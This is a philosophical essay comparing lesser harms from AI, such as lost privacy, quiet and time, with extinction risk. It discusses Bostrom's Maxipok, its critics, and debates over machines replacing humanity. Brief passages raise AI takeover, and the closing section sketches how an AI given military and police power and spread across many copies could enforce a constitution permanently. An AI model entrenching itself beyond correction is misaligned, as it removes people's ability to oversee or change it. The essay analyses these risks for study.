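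Letting communities set their own rules on AI has a large advantage over a single policy for everyone. The teacher who doesn't want to move to Manhattan and the patient who wants a cure tomorrow could both have what they want. If everyone has a real right to leave, no community can trap people in someone else's idea of a good life. Communities could also experiment. A town could ban talking machines for five years and then decide whether it preferred life without them.

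Cheating is the most obvious difficulty. The same commenter imagined someone asking an AI system for 20 extra IQ points and a university education, and telling it to keep this secret. The cheat would enjoy the slow life while outshining everyone else in it. If enough people suspected their neighbours of doing this, even honest members would be tempted to cheat too.

Online chess already has this problem, since any player can consult a program that plays better than the world champion. *State of Chess* discusses Proctor, the monitoring software that Chess.com uses in prize events for titled players. Close monitoring is acceptable at a tournament, but enforcing a village's ban on AI would mean watching people at home. The village could trust its members and accept some cheating, or search them and give up privacy to protect the human pace. Trust is more realistic where members gain little by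 cheating, so communities that don't rank people should find the rules easier to keep.

Competition from outside is harder to deal with. A slow community needs to buy medicine, metal and electricity, but it has little to sell if machines make everything more cheaply. Members could live on a basic income or shared investments, but outsiders would decide what those were worth. Their pension rules, insurance contracts and national laws would still change at machine speed, because a community that debates its own rules for a month before changing them can't make a national parliament or a bank wait. The community would also need protection from anyone who wanted its land or its people, so it would have to rely on some power strong enough to stop the strongest neighbour, and nobody could opt out of that power.

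Another problem is the cost of land, which is one reason most households in the largest Amish settlements no longer live by farming. In the earlier example, an acre beside a power line could earn $5,000 a year from housing or $50,000 from computers. If 1,000 families kept 500 such acres for themselves, they would give up $22.5 million a year, or $22,500 per family. They could afford that if AI had made everyone rich. But the figure would rise as machines became more productive, and if the state taxed land at its market value, even families who owned theirs outright might have to sell. Land in a remote valley would be cheaper, though its price would rise too once someone found a use for it.

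Permanent land trusts, tax exemptions and legal limits on noise and surveillance could deal with much of this. All of them require help from the society the community is trying to leave, so they would be easiest to get before the community's members lose their economic and political influence.

### Bias towards the familiar

Another commenter said Grace's post showed status quo bias, arguing that most of it could have been written about the industrial revolution. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one of their examples, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had very reliable power, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those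 with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one. It is unlikely that so many people in both groups happened to have the service that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect this bias. Their main example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent, which many people think would have bad consequences overall. The test has five steps:

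1. Identify the quantity that would change, in this case intelligence.
2. Ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be good. Almost nobody wants to make people less intelligent.
3. Notice that anyone who rejects both changes must think the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask them why. A quantity can take many values and few of them are best in this way, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one was.
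5. If they can't give a good reason, suspect status quo bias.

People can sometimes give a good reason for keeping a trait as it is. Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The burdens of making a change may outweigh its benefits, or the risk of disaster may be too great. Someone with a person-affecting view may deny that there is any reason to create different, better-off people. Bostrom and Ord don't think any of these is a good reason to oppose making people more intelligent.

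#### Testing privacy

To apply the test to privacy, suppose strangers can't find out about 60% of an ordinary person's life, and cheap AI monitoring would reduce that to 50%. Someone who opposes the change should ask whether 70% would also be worse than 60%. Many privacy campaigners would welcome 70%, because they already think advertisers and governments know too much. They pass the test because they want more privacy than the status quo provides.

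The view that 60% is exactly right is harder to defend. Nobody chose today's level by weighing privacy against its drawbacks. It depends heavily on how much human labour surveillance used to require, and it would be remarkable if that had happened to produce the best amount of privacy. A defender would do better to argue that too little privacy is harder to correct than too much, because a society can allow more searches later but can't make people forget what they have learned. This is a version of the argument from risk, and it gives people a reason to resist a reduction even if they don't know the ideal level.

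The test is also much weaker against a drastic change. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that its verdict is then less definite. It would be a coincidence if the best level of privacy lay between 59% and 61%, but not if it lay between 5% and 95%. Someone who objects to a world in which machines record and interpret almost everything is claiming only that the best level lies in the wider range. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlooked a way to answer it.

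Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which takes transition costs and risks into account. Suppose a poison in the water supply makes everyone slightly less intelligent, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. They argue that if the higher intelligence is welcome then, the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

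The same test can be applied to privacy. Suppose a flaw in every phone starts leaking people's conversations, and they adopt strong encryption that restores their privacy to its old level. Engineers later fix the flaw, which leaves people with more privacy than they had before the leak. Anyone who wouldn't then weaken the encryption to return to the old level has a reason to want strong encryption today. Some police officers would weaken it, so they would reach a different conclusion. The test can show people that they hold a view about privacy and aren't just attached to the present, but it can't settle whether that view is right.

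#### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. In his best-known example, someone destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person has treated the statue as a mere container for beauty, when it deserved to be valued as the particular thing it was. He also thinks that personal history with a thing can give someone a reason to keep it, and that a person who accepts nothing as given and tries to improve everything has gone badly wrong.

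Cohen's argument avoids the reversal test because it is about particular things rather than quantities. A woman who wouldn't exchange her oldest friend for a wittier AI companion might still be pleased if her friend became wittier. She objects to losing *this friend*, and there is no opposite change to compare that with. Much of what people fear losing to AI is like this, including a particular village, language or craft.

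The bias is limited. If it added 20% to the value of what already exists, a village worth 100 should be kept if its replacement would be worth 115, but not if it would be worth 200. Cohen's argument therefore gives little support to forgoing a cure for cancer to keep the present world.

Nebel (2021) argues in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's principle also covers too much. A sandcastle has value, but nobody has a duty to preserve it for ever, and nobody should cling to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Nebel then imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen loved, has become a Christian rock record label but can still be turned back. Cohen would surely want the old college restored, but his principle favours keeping whatever valuable thing exists now. This is a serious weakness when the principle is applied to AI, because once machines had replaced the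 old ways of life with something valuable, it would favour keeping the replacement.

Another philosopher, Samuel Scheffler, thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we already value, because we are attached to them. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) develops this approach. Breaking an attachment hurts, and attachments fade slowly after a loss, which explains why people want to restore what has recently gone. Quigley thinks a moderate tendency to form attachments is justified because people who always want something better are never content, like a husband who is always ready to leave his wife for a slightly better match. On this account, there is reason to restore the old college for as long as people miss it. But children who grow up after the change will be attached to the new world, so the case for restoring the old one weakens with every generation.

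Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A perfect copy of a medieval church would then be worth less than the original, so no special rule against replacing things would be needed. On either view, a planner who compares only income, health and reported happiness before and after AI overlooks a reason to keep particular things that already exist.

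### What remains exposed

The four arguments protect physical space, time, quiet and privacy to very different degrees.

| | Space | Time | Quiet | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | People can get used to smaller homes, but not to having nowhere to live | Weak, because adapting takes time | People can stop noticing a hum or constant talk | People can stop minding surveillance, but others can still misuse the data |
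| Replacement | Virtual places may satisfy some people, but they still need somewhere to live | Longer lives give people more years, at the same hectic pace | Pleasant machine company is a poor substitute for solitude | No other good gives people control over what others know |
| Opting out | Works for those who can afford the land | Works for a community's own decisions, but not for outside ones | Works well, since local rules can ban most noise and talking machines | Works in part, but enforcing a ban on AI may require monitoring |
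| Bias | A fair challenge to small losses; Cohen defends particular places | Weak against a hundredfold acceleration | A fair challenge to small losses; Cohen defends a particular quiet forest | A fair challenge to small losses, but weak against near-total exposure |

This view is most plausible for quiet, which people can protect locally and with little sacrifice. Lost time is the hardest loss to make good, because people need time to adapt, to learn to enjoy new goods and to agree on the rules of a separate community. If change comes too fast, the other losses also become harder to repair.

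## The view that extinction outweighs every lesser loss

A loss of privacy or time might take a century to repair, longer than almost anyone now alive will live. But a century is very short compared with the billions of years that galaxies will last. People who care equally about everyone who will ever live therefore tend to put preventing extinction far ahead of protecting privacy, quiet or time to think. They can take those losses seriously and still reach this conclusion, because it depends on how many people could live later.

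### The size of the future

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. He took it to contain about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. With computers of a kind that engineers had already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² calculations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The number of human-like minds that could run at once is then

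10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Bostrom repeated the estimate with biological humans for readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind. If about 10¹⁰ people lived around each star, there would be 10²³ people in all, and each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

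These numbers seem to call for reaching the stars as fast as possible. Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay loses a thin slice of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose the settled future would last *T* years, each equally good. A delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of its value, while lowering the risk of extinction by *r* gains a fraction *r*. The delay is worth accepting as long as *D* is less than *r* × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so *T* is at least a billion, and one percentage point less risk is worth a delay of at least

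0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", referred to what is lost through delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, most writers now use the phrase for what is lost by failing to expand at all.

### Maxipok

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, should treat reducing existential risk as priority "number one, two, three and four". He had already proposed the Maxipok rule in 2002, and in 2013 he restated it for anyone acting out of impartial concern for others. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An unbreakable dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, while a world in which billions of people lose their privacy for a century is an OK outcome, provided it can still recover.

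Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb and accepted that people have other moral aims. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post criticising the rule, worries that critics confuse it with a much stricter principle, and thinks the rule of thumb could be valuable even if the stricter principle is false. An official with a month to review a hundred projects might sensibly start with those that could end in disaster, while believing that other things matter too.

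Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill went further in a 2019 draft, quoted in *Eigenism* (2026). They wrote that people evaluating an action can often begin by ignoring its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, because short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

### One generation's privacy in the sum

Suppose surveillance and constant machine chatter make every life 10% worse for the next 40 years, after which life returns to normal. For eight billion people, the loss is 8 billion × 40 × 0.1, or 32 billion years of good life. That equals 320 million lives of a hundred years each, a disaster by any ordinary standard. The table shows the cut in extinction risk that would be worth as much as preventing this loss.

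| Whose lives count | Century-long lives that extinction would cost | Cut in extinction risk worth as much as preventing the 40-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today, with 40 years left on average | 3.2 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Everyone in the next 10 million years on Earth | 500 trillion | About 1 in 1.6 million |
| Biological humans across the supercluster for a billion years | 10³⁰ | About 1 in 3 × 10²¹ |
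| Digital minds across the supercluster for a billion years | 10⁴⁵ | About 1 in 3 × 10³⁶ |

The astronomer Carl Sagan published the estimate of 500 trillion future people in 1983, assuming that the population stayed the same and nobody left the planet. So even without space travel, the lesser loss is tiny compared with extinction. If it ruined those 40 years completely, it would still be only about 1/160,000 as large as the loss from extinction, on the same assumptions.

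*Eigenism* objects that this kind of impartiality alienates people from their own present. A woman who wants quiet at night doesn't expect her request to be weighed against the interests of 500 trillion strangers. Often it doesn't have to be, because the sum is a way to rank uses of limited money and effort, and a council that makes a data centre fit quieter fans takes almost nothing away from work on extinction. Preventing extinction conflicts with preventing a lesser loss only when doing one means giving up some of the other, as when a government proposes mass surveillance to catch people building biological weapons.

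### What the sum assumes

The ranking depends on four assumptions: future people matter as much as people alive today, value adds up across lives, the future will probably be good, and the lesser losses don't last.

Economists often give benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 1% a year, 10²³ people alive in 1,000 years would count as much as about 4 × 10¹⁸ people today, and extinction would still outweigh every temporary loss. But if those people lived 10,000 years from now, together they would count for far less than one person today. Bostrom says that some discounting leaves his conclusion intact, which is true only if the rate is tiny or the expansion comes soon. Otherwise, extinction is mainly a disaster for people alive now and their near descendants, and a large loss of privacy can matter as much as a small risk of extinction.

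If a future's value is the sum of the value of the lives in it, a second hundred billion happy people add as much as the first. This conflicts with common sense. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. Few people would give up a guarantee of that world for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who goes by expected value and would refuse this gamble no matter how good the better world was must think that no possible future is more than 1,000 times as good as the common-sense utopia.

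Such a ceiling makes extinction less bad than Bostrom's sum implies, but it doesn't necessarily make privacy more important. If the ceiling applies to everyone's wellbeing added together, a large surviving civilisation gets close to it whether or not one generation was watched, so extinction still far outweighs the loss of privacy. The comparison is closer if the ceiling applies only to later generations and today's losses count in full. If all later generations together count for at most a trillion lives, preventing the 40-year loss would be worth as much as cutting extinction risk by about 1 in 3,000.

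Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living. Most people think current lives are, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could surely provide at least minimally good conditions, though it might not want to. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is only a fifth of that of a certainly good future. If the chance of a good future is 50%, the expected value is zero. Below 50% it is negative, so extinction would be better than survival, and a larger future would make survival worse. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism accepts this possibility, but points out that preventing extinction is not the only way to influence the far future. Someone who expects a bad future should try to improve it, and would care about privacy mainly if losing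 it made a bad future more likely.

The comparison with extinction depends most on the assumption that the lesser losses end. If a loss of 1% of life's value lasted as long as civilisation did, it would equal the loss of 1% of 10³⁰ lives, the same as the expected loss from one percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom has defended concentrating on existential risk by suggesting that likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes that division.

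### What would be bad about extinction

If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out peacefully over the next century. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought such a universal refusal would be the greatest conceivable crime, while Jan Narveson, a twentieth-century philosopher, saw nothing bad in it. They disagreed about whether the absence of people is bad in itself, or extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would normally involve.

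Derek Parfit tested this view by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. For someone who counts only the victims, nearly all the harm comes from the first 99% of deaths. Parfit thought the last 1% made by far the greater difference, because those deaths would also end humanity's future. A few pessimists disagree with both sides and think an empty world would be better than this one, though hardly any of them would kill people to bring it about.

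On a person-affecting view, people who never come to exist lose nothing. Bostrom calculated that extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He placed this loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not completely dominating. Without the astronomical number of future lives in the calculation, a 10% loss for everyone alive is as bad as a 10% risk of killing them all.

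Bostrom replied that some people alive today might live to enjoy the settled universe, and he thought it unwise to put the chance below 1%. If extra resources kept making a person's life longer and richer without limit, even a 1% chance would give existing people an enormous stake in avoiding extinction. But it would also give them a reason to hurry, because they could die of old age while waiting for safer technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that calculations limited to existing people can therefore favour taking a high risk with AI.

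A person-affecting view also gives little weight to long-lasting losses. A surveillance state changes who meets whom and when they have children. A girl born under it in 2150 would probably never have existed without it, so on this view it hasn't made her worse off. Her lost privacy counts for as little in the decision as the lives that extinction would prevent. The view therefore shifts weight from nearly all later losses to those of people alive today.

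Someone can also put extinction first without adding up lives. Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Extinction would end friendship, singing, jokes and every village and language that people hope to save from AI, so it includes all the lesser losses they fear. This is a good reason to think extinction is worse than any one of those losses, but it doesn't establish a factor of 10²¹. Someone who accepts this argument could still choose to prevent a severe loss that is certain before reducing a very small risk of extinction.

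### Tiny chances of enormous value

If 10³⁰ lives depend on survival, a donation that lowers extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ saves an expected ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines the principle behind such results, which is that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. Accepting this principle leaves people open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However small the chance that the stranger is honest, a larger promise can make up for it.

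According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), estimates of expected lives shouldn't sway anyone too much unless the probability and the impact have reliable bounds and someone has looked for other hypotheses that the same reasoning would score as high or higher. A one in 10²⁰ chance that a donation prevents extinction is little reason to donate if nobody can rule out an equal chance that it causes extinction.

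Refusing to follow tiny probabilities also has drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Suppose a person with a guaranteed good outcome is repeatedly offered the chance to make it ten times better in return for a 1% cut in the probability of getting it. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 1,000 of them the person has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting anything. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every offer reckless. They call stopping timid, because it eventually means turning down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to hold that each exchange improves on the one before, but that the last isn't better than the first.

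The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter most even if people discount very small probabilities, according to a summary of her paper. The risk from AI also isn't tiny if Grace's estimate of 10 to 20% is roughly right. Discounting small probabilities weakens the case for one person's donation more than the case for an international treaty, which might change the risk by whole percentage points.

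The 10³⁰ itself also depends on small probabilities, since surviving this century achieves little if humanity dies out in the next. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely would raise that average to five. With eight billion people in each century, the gain would be eight billion century-long lives, or 400 million for each percentage point of risk removed. That is close to the 320 million lost to forty years of surveillance and noise.

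Bostrom's ranking therefore holds only if there is a real chance that the risk will eventually fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people have spread to so many stars that no single disaster could reach them all. A 1% chance of this would be enough to restore 10²⁸ expected lives. But the number of lives at stake is no reason to believe the chance is as high as 1%, so that estimate needs separate support.

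In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years. Experts can't agree on what a new housing rule will do in twenty or thirty years. The long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict, because nobody can undo it. One commenter on Barnett's essay added that some other broad predictions are possible. An observer five million years ago could hardly have foreseen cities, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. Predicting whether a particular AI policy makes extinction more or less likely is much harder, and weighing extinction against lesser losses doesn't answer that question.

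### If machines carry on

Barnett's main objection is that AI differs from an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably keep running, and they could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". Barnett considers the death of eight billion people an absolute disaster but argues that, because the universe would not be empty, those deaths have to be weighed against the lives that faster medical progress could save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one.

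Denkenberger, a commenter on the essay, replied that this argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by humans. If they differed by one part in a billion, the difference would still be worth 10²¹ lives on Bostrom's more cautious estimate. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably only delay the loss of human control, and only briefly by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humans would probably lose control eventually, but argued that even a 1% chance of keeping it permanently would leave an enormous amount at stake.

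The size of the difference depends on what the machines would be like. In *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that there is "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without feeling pleasure or pain, and a superintelligence might likewise fill the galaxies with machinery that feels nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would also consider it a tragedy if the machines filled space with copies of the smallest brain able to feel pleasure, because nobody in that future would have a full life or care about anyone else.

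Barnett thinks it is a mistake to suppose that only biological brains can have moral value. This answers only part of the worry, because AI systems could be capable of consciousness and still have no reason to create much of it. Both sides are guessing, since nobody has built the systems they disagree about.

The guess about how good the machines' future would be hardly affects the ranking of losses. If that future has a 30% chance of being as good as a human one and a 70% chance of being worthless, the expected loss from extinction caused by AI is 7 × 10²⁹ lives instead of 10³⁰, which still far outweighs one generation's loss of privacy. The objection changes the ranking only for someone who thinks the two futures are equally good in expectation, perhaps because they have no idea which would be better. Slight evidence would break the tie, and it could favour the machines. If the machines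 would be much happier and kinder than humans, Bostrom's calculation would imply that we should let them replace us. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they object to extinction for reasons other than the total value of the future.

AI could also help cause an extinction that, like an asteroid strike, leaves no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gives the example of a biological weapon that kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves. The power stations would fail, and the AI systems would soon stop running.

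### Never building advanced AI

Some longtermists argue that humanity could also lose most of its future by being too cautious. They think settling other stars and guarding against every natural disaster would take engineering and coordination that humans can't manage without advanced AI. If so, a civilisation that never built advanced AI would stay on Earth until something destroyed it. Even Sagan's 500 trillion lives are a negligible fraction of 10³⁰, so by Bostrom's calculation this future would be almost as bad as extinction. It would count as what he calls permanent stagnation, even if people led private, quiet and unhurried lives.

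A longtermist might therefore class a permanent ban on superintelligence as an existential catastrophe, even one meant to preserve the present way of life. But a delay of 1,000 years would use up only a millionth of a future that lasts a billion years, so by this argument people who count all future lives equally have very little reason to hurry. They do have reason to worry that a pause could become permanent. If a pause has a 2% chance of turning into a permanent ban, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of other existential catastrophes by more than about two percentage points. Clear conditions for ending the pause would lower that threshold.

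The claim that people need advanced AI to reach the stars is also uncertain. They went from the first powered flight to the Moon in 66 years without it, and given a million years they might reach the stars without it too. If so, they could refuse superintelligence, keep their slower and quieter world, and still give up very little of the distant future.

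## The view that the quality of the surviving future matters as much

Over billions of years, a loss that ends within a century hardly matters, but a small permanent loss can outweigh a small risk of extinction. MacAskill and Guive Assadi base their case against Maxipok on this point in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go. They agree with Bostrom that the distant future matters enormously, but they do not think preventing existential catastrophe is the only important way to improve it.

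### A safer world that is worth less

In their main example, small terrorist groups can build biological weapons that would kill everyone. The world's governments could merge into a single strong government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would make authoritarian control permanent and reduce cultural and moral diversity, so civilisation would be worth 5% less at all later times.

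If extinction is worth 0 and a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, then a 99% chance of survival without the government has an expected value of 0.99. With the government, survival is certain, but the future is worth only 0.95. A lasting 5% loss is far below either threshold Greaves suggested for an existential catastrophe, so someone who follows Maxipok would support the government, even though it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

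MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ) × *K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks doing nothing useful. For the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 1 and the second is 1 × (−0.05), for a total of −0.04. Maxipok uses only the first part.

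In the example, if an action completely removes a risk *p* but reduces all later value by a fraction *d*, it changes the expected value from 1 − *p* to 1 − *d*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *d*. A government that reduced all later value by 5% would have to remove a risk of more than 5%.

This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the loss is certain to last and that the danger will pass. If the loss had only a one in ten chance of becoming permanent, the expected long-run loss would be 0.5%, and accepting it to remove a 1% risk of extinction would be worthwhile. This is a reason to attach expiry dates to emergency powers, and MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them. If the danger persisted, so that terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, humanity would have only about an even chance of surviving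 7,000 years, and ending that danger for good would easily justify a 5% loss.

### Dichotomy

Bostrom claims that likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this claim Dichotomy. It holds that the value of possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". A graph would show one hump near zero and another at some high value, with very little between them. If that is right, a permanent 5% loss can't happen. A surviving civilisation would end up close to the top, and the only way to improve the distant future would be to move it from the low hump to the high one.

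#### Convergence on the good

Dichotomy would be true if every reasonably good society kept improving until it was close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many would. A society that had reached 1% of what was possible might then be certain to reach 90%.

The economics of wealth gives this some support. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing, but helping the millionth person does as much good as helping the first. Someone who became unimaginably rich and cared even slightly about doing good might therefore spend nearly everything on it.

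But some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting galaxies like stamps. Competition for rank can use up any amount of wealth too. If only one person wants to be the richest, they can stop once they are, but if many people want it, each has to keep outspending the others. Generous people could also be mistaken about what is good and fill the galaxies with temples to a god who doesn't exist. And an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

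One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, thinks people would agree more than this suggests. If they want to do whatever is right, and not just promote a favourite cause, they should reach similar conclusions as they share evidence. But the commenter accepts that this doesn't apply to people with fixed aims, since evidence won't reconcile someone who wants to help chickens with someone who wants to help cows. People could also agree on a mistaken view, and the future would then be far from the best possible even though everyone meant well.

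#### A low ceiling on value

If no future can be much better than a free, happy world of a hundred billion people, most surviving civilisations might come close to the maximum. This supports Dichotomy only if the maximum lies in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving futures to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't already near it.

Even a ceiling in the right place does not limit how bad the future can get. A hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times as bad, even though making a wonderful world ten times bigger may not make it ten times better. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of star systems within reach at roughly 10²². If a single happy solar system is close to the ceiling, a future that used all those systems to cause suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave such a future more than a 1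 in 10²² chance would have to prefer extinction to survival, which is the opposite of what Maxipok implies.

The same commenter doubts that vast numbers of people would go on living lives they would rather end, because they could end them. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat, which matters a great deal when a probability of 1 in 10²² is enough.

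#### Extreme value in the best uses of resources

The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best possible use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than almost anything else people would do with them. *Against Maxipok* calls this hypothetical best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that filled space with valorium would be so valuable that any other would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

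Some people report experiences far better than the rest of their lives. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In one survey cited in *Beyond Existential Risk*, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly.

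A thought experiment also counts against extreme differences. One option is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best of a person's life so far. The other is three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by almost ten years no better than being unconscious. Most people would probably take the first. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so this choice implies that the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, since evolution shaped humans to survive and not to be happy. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about this argument.

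### Futures that differ by degrees

Their main reply works even if valorium exists. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and only some would use their share well. If groups that produced valorium held 30% of the stars, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. That share could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the values of possible futures would no longer cluster near zero and near the maximum.

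The commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that dividing space among a huge number of groups could have the opposite effect. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of using its territory well. With one group, the future is worth either everything or almost nothing. With ten equal groups, it is worth 10% on average and typically varies by about 9 percentage points. With a million groups, the variation shrinks to 0.03 points, so all surviving futures are worth nearly the same. The commenter concludes that avoiding extinction before the division would then matter most.

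This is right about the clustering, but people might still be able to move the whole cluster. If every group inherited the same founding law or the same design of AI adviser, a better law or design might raise each group's chance from 10% to 11%. That would add a tenth to the expected value of the future, as much as raising humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 88%.

MacAskill and Assadi also point out that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. They argue that someone who gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to the view that the value of futures varies smoothly should therefore think there is a substantial chance of a future with intermediate value.

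A defender of Dichotomy could reply that far more is at stake if it is true, so people should act as if it were. MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If a theory on which the best uses are 1,000 times better than the rest deserves extra weight for its high stakes, a theory on which they are 100,000 times better deserves even more. Pascal's mugging raises the same problem, with the stranger's promises in place of moral theories.

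Another commenter raises a harder objection by defending a weaker form of Dichotomy. On this view, most permanent changes for the worse would leave a future worth less than 10% of what it could have been. Such changes would already count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would try to prevent them. A permanent loss of exactly 5% would be possible but rare. The commenter also complains that *Against Maxipok* shows that better actions than Maxipok's exist, but not that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed the rule.

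MacAskill's own work gives the weaker form some support. In the *Better Futures* series, he and Fin Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they use space. A future that scored 80% on each of ten factors would be worth only about 11% as much as the best one. If good futures are this fragile, many lasting mistakes would be large enough to count as existential catastrophes. Followers of Maxipok and its critics would both try to prevent those mistakes, so their dispute would be partly about labels. They would still disagree about lasting losses of a few per cent, which might include a permanent loss of privacy.

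### Whether lesser losses can last

Even if surviving futures vary in quality by degrees, people today may be unable to influence which one occurs. Empires have fallen, dictators have died, and England changed its official religion several times within a single generation. A sceptic can reasonably expect the effects of a treaty or a surveillance law to disappear over a million years, whereas extinction can't be undone.

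Forethought replies that the long-run effects of extinction may also partly fade. MacAskill, who wrote this part of the series, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation in humanity's place and, if none did, about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of space. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 75% chance that someone else would use the resources humans left behind. If they used them as well as humans would have, preventing human extinction would be worth only a quarter of what it first seemed. They are guesses about events nobody has observed, but a sceptic who dismisses the estimates as unpredictable also needs a reason to think the region would stay empty.

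MacAskill's main reply is that a turbulent past doesn't guarantee a turbulent future, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before settling in one slot. Societies have kept changing because rulers die, children disagree with their parents, inventions upset the balance of power and rivals interfere. Advanced technology could weaken all of these causes. Rulers might live indefinitely or choose the values of the minds that succeed them, and eventually there might be few important inventions left to make.

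#### Institutions enforced by AI

Governments could use AI to make a constitution last far longer than any human institution has. MacAskill, drawing on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, describes how a dominant power might do it:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the system power over military and police machines, and has it watch for anyone building machines that don't obey the constitution.
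3. It stores copies in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
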